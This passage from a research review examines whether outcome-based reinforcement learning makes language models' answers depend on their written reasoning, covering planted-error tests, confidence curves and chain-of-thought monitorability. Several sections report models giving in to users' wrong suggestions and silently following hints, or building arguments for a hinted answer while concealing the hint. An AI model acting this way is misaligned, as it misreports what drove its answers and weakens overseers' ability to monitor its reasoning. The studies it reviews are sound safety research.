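Error propagation does not have this problem, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong. Jia and Mu applied the different instructions only to continuations that ended in the right answer, so changing the wording could not affect which cases counted as error propagation. R1-Distill's low rate of error propagation is therefore much better established than its high rate of self-correction.

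### What R1-Distill can show about reinforcement learning

R1-Distill is a distilled model, trained to imitate R1's outputs without a reward. Jia and Mu, however, describe it as trained by reinforcement learning and suggest that this training taught it to check its own work. R1-Distill may have picked up habits that R1 learned through reinforcement learning, but its behavior is indirect evidence of the reward's effects.

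They also planted the errors in an unusual place, the step-by-step solution that R1-Distill writes after thinking at length in a separate section. If the thinking was still in the context, the model could have recovered by going back to it. In that case, a model that relied heavily on its thinking would resist the planted errors very well.

Still, something other than difficulty must explain the result. R1-Distill answered only 20.2% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly, half of Llama's rate, yet it followed a quarter as many errors. Artificially low accuracy may partly explain this. Jia and Mu always took the model's most probable next token, and it scored 38.5% on GSM8K. It scores about 85% in DeepSeek's own tests, which sample from the probabilities. Jia and Mu also kept only solutions with at least four steps after the thinking, which left 1,603 continuations and a different mix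 of questions.

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version would have been cleaner, and Jia and Mu tried this with Gemma. The base model rarely wrote its solution in the three or more separate steps the test required. When shown three worked examples, it reached 76% accuracy on GSM8K, but none of its solutions had enough steps. This left nowhere to plant an error, so the comparison can't show whether instruction tuning changes dependence on the written reasoning.

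### Following an error out of habit

Models sometimes follow an error that they could easily have corrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the model's own response or in the user's message, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

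If a model is right 80% of the time when the error comes from the user and 28% of the time when the error is in its own text, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. Tsui found a similar average, 64.5%, for 14 models without reasoning training. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they followed.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui also counted words such as "wait" and "however" in fine-tuning datasets. The typical example contained none in several ordinary datasets and between 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models.

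So a model can learn to resist planted errors without any reward, by imitating text that contains corrections, and R1-Distill was trained on a great deal of such text. The experiment with "Wait" also suggests that an error carrying through to the answer is weaker evidence that the model needs its written reasoning. An instruction-tuned model that follows "340 + 58" to 398 may be able to get 408 but lack the habit of going back to check. Its answer depends on the text in the sense that changing the text changed the answer, but training could remove that dependence by teaching the model to check its earlier steps.

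### Right answers after wrong thinking

A model can also resist a planted error by reaching a wrong conclusion in its thinking and then giving the correct answer, which is neither ordinary bypass nor open correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted a small arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's thinking. After the model finished thinking, they compared the conclusion of the thinking with the answer that followed. In one case, the thinking ended at $20, but the model then correctly answered $18.

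Three distilled versions of R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, usually reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking and then gave a right answer. On GSM8K, this happened in 55% to 78% of their responses, while fewer than 6% corrected the error openly. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, more often recovered within its thinking, a difference that counting only final answers would have missed. It did so on 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and 81.9% of a harder set, MATH500, and gave a right answer after wrong thinking on only 20.1% and 10.8%.

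Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally and fix it when they answer. They tested two other explanations. To check whether the models were remembering answers, they wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, and the pattern remained. It also remained when they hid the question to check whether the models were ignoring their thinking and starting again from the question.

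Hiding the question does not fully settle the matter, because written reasoning usually repeats the problem's figures, and a model could use them to solve the problem afresh. R1's distilled versions also tend to write out steps after their thinking, so they may have redone the sum in those steps. But with the question hidden, a model could get the figures only from its thinking, unless it recognised the problem and remembered the answer. Its answers therefore probably depended on the written text, although they contradicted the text's conclusion. If so, a model can rely heavily on its reasoning even when planted errors rarely carry through to its answers.

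The models seldom recovered from their own mistakes in this way. Without a planted error, the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning went wrong on 17.5% of the GSM8K problems, and it still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases. The largest model did so in about one in eleven of the cases where its own reasoning went wrong. Difficulty partly explains these low rates, because a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it cannot solve, while researchers often plant errors in problems it can.

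*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to treat planted errors as a special case. It describes a model that learned from examples to correct planted errors reliably but did not apply this skill to its own errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting text in a different style partway through the reasoning can also make it harder for a model to recover, even if the text contains no factual error.

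### Comparing training stages within one family

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of reinforcement learning because it compares versions of the same model at different stages of training. The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to write flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code, logic and law, with each piece arguing plausibly for one wrong answer. They placed this flawed reasoning at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. They then had o3 judge which answer each part of the response supported, which they call the part's stance.

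Their score has two conditions:

- **Stance consistency:** the reasoning, any explanation after it and the final answer all support the same answer, or the model names the flaw that made it change direction. This must hold both for the model's ordinary response and for its response to the planted reasoning.
- **Causal influence:** after the planted reasoning, either the model's new reasoning or its final answer supports something different from before.

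A model passes on a problem only if it meets both conditions. Suppose it originally reasoned to A and answered A, and the planted reasoning argues for C. The possible outcomes include these:

| What the model does next | Consistent | Influenced | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names the flaw, reasons to A and answers A | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons to A without mentioning the flaw and answers A | No | No | No |
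| Reasons to C and then answers A | No | Yes | No |

By this definition, a model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer fails. Han and colleagues give an example of a faithful response in which the model openly corrects the error, but under their formula that response can pass only if the model originally supported a different answer. The score therefore penalises the careful self-checking that one might hope reinforcement learning would teach.

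The last row shows a different problem. The formula records causal influence because the reasoning changed, even though the answer did not. Phan and colleagues found this pattern in R1's distilled versions. In about half of the responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss models that met the influence condition, the planted text had changed only the reasoning. So causal influence here is a looser property than dependence, which concerns the answer.

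The table shows the results for Olmo-3-7B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. Coverage is the share of problems on which the planted reasoning disagreed with the model's original reasoning. Han and colleagues left out the other problems, where the model had nothing to change.

| Training | MiMo-7B score | Olmo-3-7B score | MiMo-7B coverage | Olmo-3-7B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 | 65.87 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
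| SFT only | 60.05 | 61.38 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| RL only | 58.74 | not tested | 0.54 | not tested |
| SFT, then RL | 46.32 | 50.93 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The score fell by 13.7 points in MiMo and 10.5 points in Olmo after reinforcement learning was added to SFT. Coverage barely changed in either family, so these are the most reliable comparisons in the table. Han and colleagues suggest that SFT trains a model on coherent whole responses, whereas RLVR rewards only the format and the final answer. To support this, they scored the outputs of R1's distilled versions with a publicly available reward for writing in clear steps, and inconsistent responses scored slightly higher than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63). This evidence is weak because DeepSeek did not train those models with that reward.

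### Whether the drop is a fall in dependence

Across the twelve models in the main study, most failures came from unexplained changes of stance after the planted reasoning, and fewer from a lack of causal influence. In the distilled versions of R1, for example, these changes accounted for 63% to 72% of failures. A lower score therefore usually means that the parts of a response are less consistent with each other, not that the answer depends less on the reasoning.

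MiMo, the family with the largest drop, is an exception. Lack of causal influence accounted for 69% of failures in the version trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, compared with 38% in the version trained with reinforcement learning alone. These failures made up about 37% and 16% of all the problems counted, respectively. Unexplained changes of stance were less common in the version with both kinds of training, at about 15% of problems compared with 22%. Its lower score therefore comes entirely from planted reasoning that had no effect.

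The 13.7-point drop could be a real fall in dependence. But the formula also records no influence when a model refutes the planted argument and returns to its original answer, so the model may just have become better at spotting bad arguments. The results by subject are compatible with this second explanation. In mathematics, where a flaw is easiest to prove, the version with both kinds of training scored 7.1, against 33.5 for the version with reinforcement learning alone. In law, the version with both scored higher, at 85.8 against 77.9. Han and colleagues give no such breakdown for the SFT-only version, so the cause of the drop remains uncertain.

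Unequal coverage complicates the comparison between these two versions of MiMo. In mathematics, coverage was 0.97 for the version with both kinds of training and 0.57 for the other, so mathematics, a low-scoring subject, counted for more in the first version's total. If all seven subjects counted equally, the scores would be 48.0 and 57.2, and the gap would shrink from 12.4 points to 9.3. The mix of subjects therefore explains only about a quarter of the gap, although the two versions still faced different problems within each subject.

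The result for reinforcement learning alone is the most direct evidence here about the reward's effect, because that model had no earlier training in imitating reasoning. Its score of 58.74 is almost the same as the base model's 59.33, which counts against the idea that outcome rewards always make answers depend less on the written reasoning. The dependence may still have changed, since coverage fell from 0.69 to 0.54 and the two scores describe different sets of problems. A rise in consistency could also have cancelled out a fall in influence.

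If the reward lowers the score only after SFT, the two stages may interact. SFT on long reasoning could teach a model phrases for doubting and correcting itself, and the reward could then make the model use them more often because they help it reach right answers. This would explain why neither stage changed MiMo's score much by itself, but it is only a guess. Testing it would require counting open corrections at each stage.

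Preference tuning may also explain some or all of Olmo's 10.5-point drop. Olmo 3 models go through preference tuning by DPO between SFT and RLVR, so the version that Han and colleagues label as SFT followed by reinforcement learning has probably had DPO as well. In Dalton's experiments on the related Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, most of the change in how strongly the model responded to its own statements came during DPO. Running Han and colleagues' test on the checkpoint saved between DPO and RLVR would show how much of the drop came from preference tuning.

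## How instruction-tuned, reasoning-trained and distilled models differ

Researchers can also leave the reasoning unedited and test when the model settles on its answer. If the model has its answer before it writes anything, the reasoning contributes little to it. Settling earlier after outcome-based training would support the view that the reward leaves the reasoning optional, while settling later would support the view that it makes answers depend more on the reasoning.

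Dalton separates two senses of "settled". The right answer can be available, meaning the model could give it at some point in its reasoning, or stable, meaning the model would keep giving it at every later point. If a model multiplying 17 by 24 could answer 408 after one line, lost it after a slip in the third line and recovered it in the fifth, the answer would be available after the first line but stable only from the fifth.

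### Confidence curves for eight models

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion Llama), two reasoning-trained models from Alibaba (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B), and three distilled versions of R1 with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions:

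- CSQA, on common sense
- StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts
- MuSR, puzzles told as short stories
- questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test
- GPQA, the difficult science questions

They chose most of these sets because earlier research had found that written reasoning helps little on them.

They used a truncation test, as CIR does. They asked the model for an answer before the first reasoning step and after each step, and recorded the probability of the answer it eventually gave. These probabilities form a confidence curve, which is flat if the steps hardly affect the answer.

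The distilled models gave a different answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning-trained ones. The distilled models' curves rose clearly, often jumping at the last step. The instruction-tuned models' curves were mostly flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA.

The two reasoning-trained models differed from each other. Qwen3-32B's curves were often flat, again except on GPQA, while QwQ-32B's probabilities moved more, even when its answer stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on reasoning therefore does not produce one typical curve. Alibaba has not published QwQ-32B's full training recipe, so the difference is hard to explain.

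### What the change rates hide

The averages suggest that reasoning-trained models use their reasoning about as little as instruction-tuned models do. Accuracy before and after reasoning gives a different picture. The table shows both figures for the 32-billion-parameter models on some of the question sets:

| Question set | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
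| CSQA | 87% → 86% | 85% → 84% | 84% → 87% | 19% → 86% |
| StrategyQA | 69% → 78% | 71% → 78% | 73% → 81% | 47% → 78% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87% → 82% | 86% → 89% | 85% → 90% | 86% → 86% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34% → 36% | 32% → 89% | 40% → 93% | 37% → 80% |
| GPQA | 36% → 47% | 42% → 63% | 40% → 64% | 38% → 61% |

On the LSAT's analytical questions, which are logic puzzles, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 57 points. Accuracy cannot rise by more than the share of answers that change, so the model changed at least 57% of its answers there. The low average comes from datasets like CSQA, where the model was usually right without reasoning. The reasoning-trained models changed their answers most where they could not answer directly, as expected from the argument from necessity.

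With reasoning, the reasoning-trained and instruction-tuned models each changed about a quarter of their answers, but the reasoning-trained models' changes were far more often corrections. Reasoning raised accuracy by 13.6 points for the reasoning-trained models and by 0.6 points for the instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models changed almost as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones. These figures are averages over nine question sets, counting the three parts each of MuSR and the LSAT separately.

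A model can come to depend on such reasoning just by imitating it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was not itself trained with a reward, yet it gained 43 points on the same logic puzzles.

### Why distilled models change their answers so often

Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned general procedures from R1's worked solutions and apply them even to common-sense questions. They add that these models, unlike the other two kinds, had no later training on human preferences, so training pushed them less toward reasoning that people like.

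A simpler explanation is that the distilled models start out unsure. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this as entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that every option is equally likely. On CSQA, the average before reasoning was 0.59 for distilled models and about 0.13 for the other two kinds. StrategyQA was the exception, with 0.72 for the reasoning-trained models and 0.46 for the distilled ones. (On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to a probability of about 80% for one answer, so even that model may have a clear favourite.)

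The distilled models may also be bad at answering without reasoning first. All three scored 19% or 20% on CSQA without reasoning, which is what guessing among five options gives. If the first answer is a guess, it will differ from the final one about 80% of the time, whatever the reasoning contains. The 32-billion-parameter model probably doesn't score this low from lack of knowledge, since it scored 86% on LSAT reading comprehension without reasoning. Most of its fine-tuning examples put long reasoning before the answer, so it may handle some prompts badly when it has to answer immediately.

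In that case the answers still depend on the reasoning, because the model gets them wrong without it. But the dependence may be shallow, since almost any reasoning might work. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test this by swapping in reasoning from other questions.

Other studies of distilled models only partly agree. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar truncation test in which a distilled medical model did not choose its option first and justify it afterwards. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Instruct models with distilled versions of R1 at three sizes and found no consistent difference in timing. After each step, they decoded the model's internal activity to see whether it already favoured the correct answer, then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. From the instruction-tuned to the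 distilled model, the share of steps on which the two agreed changed by −0.005 at 7 billion parameters, +0.056 at 14 billion and −0.106 at 32 billion.

The last figure comes almost entirely from one question set, MMLU-Pro, and shrinks to −0.012 without it. The three instruction-tuned models differ mainly in size, yet they scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897 on that set. Scores on it vary too much within one kind of model to be used to detect a small effect of training.

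Fu and colleagues disagree with Lewis-Lim and colleagues more directly. They conclude that distilled models share the causal weaknesses of ordinary language models and that only RLVR brings models closer to the ideal structure. DeepSeek-R1, their main example of an RLVR-trained model, became significantly less accurate on all six tasks they tried when they randomized the steps it writes after its thinking section. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. GPT-4's accuracy fell significantly on only two of its six tasks, although it lost much more on multiplication than R1, which lost 34%.

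But the two teams changed different text. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cut short the thinking section. When Fu and colleagues randomized R1's thinking and kept the steps after it, accuracy barely changed on any task. The thinking may still have shaped those steps, which the model then used to answer. Fu and colleagues' ideal also requires a model to resist misleading remarks, so a distilled model could rely heavily on its reasoning and still fall short of that ideal.

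### Why an unchanged answer does not prove post-hoc reasoning

A model can use its reasoning even if it ends with the answer it started with. For example, it might start with 40% probability on B and 35% on C, work through both options, and finish with 97% on B. The reasoning didn't change the answer, but it removed most of the uncertainty, and a different argument might have led to C. Reasoning of this kind could explain the movement in QwQ-32B's curves.

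A model can also start with a clear answer and still change it to follow its written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports tests of five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On most of them, a probe could predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On questions about anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone, the models mostly didn't need the reasoning, since replacing it with dots changed only 2% to 14% of their answers. Yet they changed 52% to 78% of their answers to those questions when the researchers substituted reasoning edited to imply the opposite answer.

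When the researchers repeated the probe on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning-trained model, the probe predicted the answer less well on every task except anachronisms. They suggest that reinforcement learning pushes models like this one to work out more of the answer in the text. That would support the view that outcome rewards make answers depend more on written reasoning, but GPT-OSS-20B comes from a different company than the five instruction-tuned models and differs from them in much more than its reward.

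On harder problems, reasoning-trained models do settle on an answer while they write. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) covers gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to MATH-500 problems, confidence in the final answer was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. The shift between the two seems to happen within about one sentence. Where it happens varies between model families, and a good deal of text usually follows it. A flat curve on common-sense questions is therefore weak evidence about how the same kind of model behaves in mathematics.

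Confidence curves also don't show whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to some questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the hinted answer often rose step by step through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. In the reasoning-trained models, confidence was high from the start and stayed high, even when the written reasoning cited the hint as a basis for the answer.

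### Earlier evidence on instruction and preference tuning

Before RLVR became common, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, asked whether the earlier stages of training weaken dependence. On arithmetic, word problems and logic, they used the two tests that Fu and colleagues, from the same group, later adopted, changing either the reasoning or the instruction. They also tried supplying a correct solution and rewording the instruction. Depending on which changes had a significant effect, they assigned each model and task to one of four causal structures. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 chat models on six tasks:

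| Structure | Reasoning affects the answer | Instruction directly affects the answer | Cases out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No | 4 |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 |

In post-hoc reasoning, the question determines both the written reasoning and the answer, so the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed this pattern on addition. When GPT-3.5's written reasoning for a sum was wrong, its answer was still right more than 60% of the time.

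In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, changing the reasoning moved accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points in the base model, 17.9 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 13.8 after direct preference optimization (DPO). On multiplication, the effect fell from 16.4 points in the base model to 9.1 after SFT and 2.6 after DPO. The effect of changing the instruction rose from 11.1 points in the base model to 15.6 after SFT, then fell to 6.6 after DPO.

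Accuracy also fell from 31.3% to 27.5% over the three versions, so it could drop slightly less in the later versions when the researchers corrupted their reasoning. A measure that Fu and colleagues introduced later corrects for this.

Bao and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF weaken the causal structure, but their "RLHF" model was trained with DPO, and none of the three versions was trained with a reward for correct answers. Their finding is about older models and may not apply to newer training recipes. In Dalton's addition experiments with Olmo-3, DPO made the model more sensitive to its own statements.

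### Tulu before and after RLVR

Testing the reward's effect directly requires versions of the same model saved immediately before and after RLVR. The developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 released such checkpoints, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used them in *Many Biases, One Circuit* to study how models respond to a user's wrong suggestion. They took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, added a remark such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong, and checked whether the model switched to the suggested option.

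For Tulu-3-8B, they compared answering immediately with reasoning first. The table shows how often the model gave in:

| Questions | Checkpoint | Answering immediately | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | DPO | 79% | 19% |
| Arithmetic | RLVR | 90% | 1% |
| Knowledge | DPO | 88% | 63% |
| Knowledge | RLVR | 96% | 65% |

The user's remark in favor of a wrong option makes the direct path from question to answer and the path through the written reasoning lead to different answers. Without reasoning, the RLVR checkpoint chooses the user's wrong option on 90% of the arithmetic questions, but it almost never does after writing out its working. The final answer must therefore come from the calculation in the text, or at least from the extra computation that writing allows. Replacing the working with filler text would distinguish between these two explanations.

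On arithmetic, reasoning reduced giving in by 60 points at the DPO checkpoint and by 89 points at the RLVR checkpoint. This is some of the best evidence that an RLVR stage made the written reasoning matter more. But RLVR may have either made the model follow its reasoning more closely or made the reasoning itself more accurate and less swayed by the remark. Dalton's swaps between Olmo checkpoints pointed to better reasoning, with no sign of a change in how the model used it. Repeating the swaps on Tulu would show whether the same is true of that model.

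The model made no such gain on the knowledge questions, where it gave in about as often after reasoning at both checkpoints. Gupta and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects an answer when the model can recompute it from the question. A model can add two numbers again, but if it only half remembers a fact, more reasoning may just produce arguments for the user's option. In addition, Tulu 3's RLVR stage rewarded mathematics and precise instruction-following, so the model got little practice at defending facts.

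The samples are small, with 129 arithmetic and 111 knowledge cases across both checkpoints, and the cases are not exactly the same for each checkpoint. The program that extracted the answers also misread some of the reasoning. These problems could shift the figures by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 19% to 1%.

RLVR also made immediate answers easier to sway. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option in five pairs of checkpoints, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The effect was larger in the final checkpoint than in the DPO checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose weights had changed 45 times less during RLVR than the 8-billion-parameter model's. Testing only immediate answers would therefore suggest that RLVR made these models less reliable, although Tulu-3-8B became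 more reliable on arithmetic when it could reason first.

### How much can differ besides the reward

Gupta and colleagues also show that comparing released models can be misleading. Meta trained an instruction-tuned model from the same Llama base as Tulu-3-8B. A cue raised the probability of the wrong option by about 0.15 less in Meta's model than in Tulu's RLVR checkpoint. The RLVR stage had added only 0.050 to 0.075 on the same kinds of question, so the rest of the training made two to three times as much difference as the reward.

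Most of the comparisons between kinds of model have this problem:

| Comparison | What differs besides an outcome-based reward |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B | Pretraining, fine-tuning data, preference training |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Extra pretraining on mathematics, fine-tuning data, preference training; the distilled model had no reward |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 | Almost everything |
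| Mistral-7B base, SFT and DPO | One stage at a time, none with an outcome-based reward |
| Tulu-3-8B at DPO and RLVR | The questions used for RLVR and the additional training |

Of these comparisons, only the last isolates an RLVR stage. Han and colleagues' comparison of MiMo's base model with the version trained by reinforcement learning alone also does so, and the two models' scores were almost identical. Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of the reward, because the model also sees new questions and trains for longer. A stricter control would be to train a second copy from the same DPO checkpoint on the same questions for the same number of steps, but with rewards assigned at random. If the second copy's answers came to depend on its reasoning just as much, rewarding correct answers would not be the cause.

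## Whether models admit to using hints more as outcome-based training continues

A model's written reasoning may omit something that influenced its answer, such as a remark by the user, even when the answer depends heavily on that reasoning. Researchers measure this with hint tests, which count how often the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer. Outcome-based training rewards only the final answer, so any effect it has on how often models mention hints must be indirect.

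### Why the reward might encourage mentions, and why it might not

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest how a reward for correct answers could lead a model to mention hints. For example, a question might come with the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. A model that writes this down can weigh it, reasoning that professors are usually right but the arguments for C look weak, so this one may have misread the question. If weighing hints in writing produces more right answers, training will reinforce it, which is the argument from necessity applied to a hint instead of a calculation.

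But following a simple hint takes no calculation. A model can read that the answer is C and answer C in a single pass. If the hint is right 75% of the time, a model that follows it earns an average reward of 0.75 whether or not it mentions the hint. Mentioning the hint increases the reward only if doing so makes a right answer more likely. Most training problems contain no hints, so a model would have to learn to mention what it uses on other problems and carry that habit over.

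### Reasoning-trained models compared with ordinary ones

Chua and Evans tested three reasoning-trained models and seven ordinary instruction-tuned ones on MMLU questions, with seven kinds of cue. They counted a mention only if the reasoning described the cue's effect on the answer, so repeating the professor's opinion was not enough. The table shows hint acknowledgement for five of the cues:

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
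|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

When the cue was a professor's opinion, DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, scored 7%. The reasoning-trained models often wrote two to five times as much, so they might have mentioned cues only because they mentioned everything. Chua and Evans checked this with a score that also penalises mentions of cues that did not change the answer. The reasoning-trained models still scored much higher than the ordinary ones, although on the last two cues in the table they did no better than mentioning cues at random.

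These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1 and V3 have the same base model, but they differ in their fine-tuning data and preference training as well as in their rewards. QwQ-32B-Preview's counterpart has 72 billion parameters, more than twice as many. Models can also learn to acknowledge hints by imitation. A distilled version of Llama-70B, fine-tuned on R1's responses without any reward, acknowledged the professor's opinion 48% of the time, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version almost never did. The distilled model matched R1 less closely on the black square, which it acknowledged 9% of the time, compared with 25% for R1.

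The ordinary models may also have learned not to mention hints. Preference training scores the whole response, and a judge who doesn't know that a hint changed the answer may mistake a mention of it for confusion. To test this, Chua and Evans took pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, one mentioning the hint and one not, and had GPT-4o rate how well each followed instructions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o preferred the response that didn't mention the hint in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model that wrote them. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stands in for the reward models that companies use. If preference training does discourage mentions, outcome-based rewards may help mainly by not discouraging them, since they would score both responses the same.

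### A gain that comes early in training

Measuring one model repeatedly during training avoids most of these problems. According to both *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) and *Lie to Me*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that outcome-based training improved hint acknowledgement early on but that the improvement then levelled off.

Xiong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two small models that already reasoned at length, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. They trained copies with GRPO for 800 steps on different kinds of problem, rewarding only accuracy and format. A second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced it. Their score multiplies the share of influenced cases that the monitor caught by the share of other cases that it correctly cleared. If it caught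 80% and cleared 90%, the score is 0.72. The table shows the average gains for the two models:

| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

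This way of calculating the gains exaggerates the pattern. The first column compares the best early checkpoint with the starting model, and the second compares later checkpoints with that early peak. If the scores varied only at random, the first column would still show a gain and the second would show little. The drop after mathematics training is harder to explain this way, because the second period is longer, giving more chances for a high score.

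Among the kinds of training data, instruction-following problems, in which a program checks whether the response meets stated requirements, gave the largest early gain in the score. They may teach a model to take account of everything in the prompt, including a hint. The score did not reliably rise with accuracy. After training only on instruction-following, the smaller model's reasoning became easier to monitor, but the model became less accurate.

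Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, compared successive training stages of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They planted a wrong answer as a hint in the text around each of 100 questions that all the checkpoints could usually answer correctly. The SFT checkpoint followed the hint most often and concealed it least. Its written reasoning often included the right answer, a mention of the conflict with the hint, and a statement that it would give the hinted answer anyway. After DPO, the model followed fewer hints but more often constructed an argument for the hinted answer and presented it as its own. RLVR reduced hint-following further and left concealment about the same.

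So in this model, the main changes in disclosure came before RLVR. Disclosure could still have risen early in RLVR and then fallen, since Dhoot and colleagues tested only the checkpoints before and after it.

### What a plateau could mean

Disclosure may plateau because training never rewards it directly. Training might first strengthen general habits, such as discussing the whole prompt, that lead the model to mention hints. Once those habits stop improving accuracy, training would no longer increase disclosure. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the model from the plateau onward, giving one a small bonus for naming hints that influenced its answers. If that copy then disclosed new kinds of hints more often than the other, the missing reward would be a likely cause.

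Another explanation is that in the remaining silent cases, the model can follow the hint without written reasoning. If so, models should rarely follow a hint silently when it takes work to use. Dhoot and colleagues tested this on eleven models, using difficult science questions that each model could normally answer. They replaced a plainly stated answer with a rule that the model had to work out, such as a piece of modular arithmetic. All eleven models followed the plain hints more often than chance, and much of this was silent. GPT-5.5 silently followed them 38 percentage points more often than chance. When the models had to work out the hint, silent following fell close to the chance level for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it almost always said so.

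That fits the second explanation, but a further experiment complicates it. Dhoot and colleagues tried five kinds of calculated hint at three levels of difficulty and measured how much each model needed written reasoning to work them out. This need did not predict how often a model followed the hint silently. Opus 4.8, for example, could do most of the long multiplications without writing anything, yet the rate of silent following never exceeded 30% for any model on any kind of calculated hint. Models that can work out a hint without written reasoning are able to follow it silently, but many still write out the working.

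*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* gives more direct evidence that a hint can influence an answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Using small instruction-tuned models, the researchers took reasoning that had been influenced by a professor's opinion but never mentioned it, and placed it after the same question without the opinion. The hinted answer became more probable in every combination of model and question set, so part of the hint's influence had passed through the text. Adding the opinion while keeping the original reasoning usually raised the probability too, so the hint also had an effect that didn't depend on changing the reasoning. But for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning-trained model, the reasoning made the hinted answer less probable on average when the hint appeared as metadata.

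### Whether the test itself has a ceiling

The test itself may also cause a plateau. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers by chance 1% to 5% of the time. If a hint appears to change 10% of answers, but a fifth of those changes happened by chance, a model that admitted to using the hint every time it did would score only 80%.

Errors by the judge can lower the highest possible score much further. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time but found only 31% of the real mentions. With such a judge, a model that mentioned the hint every time would score about 31%. The judge also made the opposite error, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

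*Lie to Me* shows how much the choice of judge matters for recent models. It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, overall acknowledgement was 69.7%. With keyword rules followed by a panel of three other models, it was 82.6%. The table shows some of the models:

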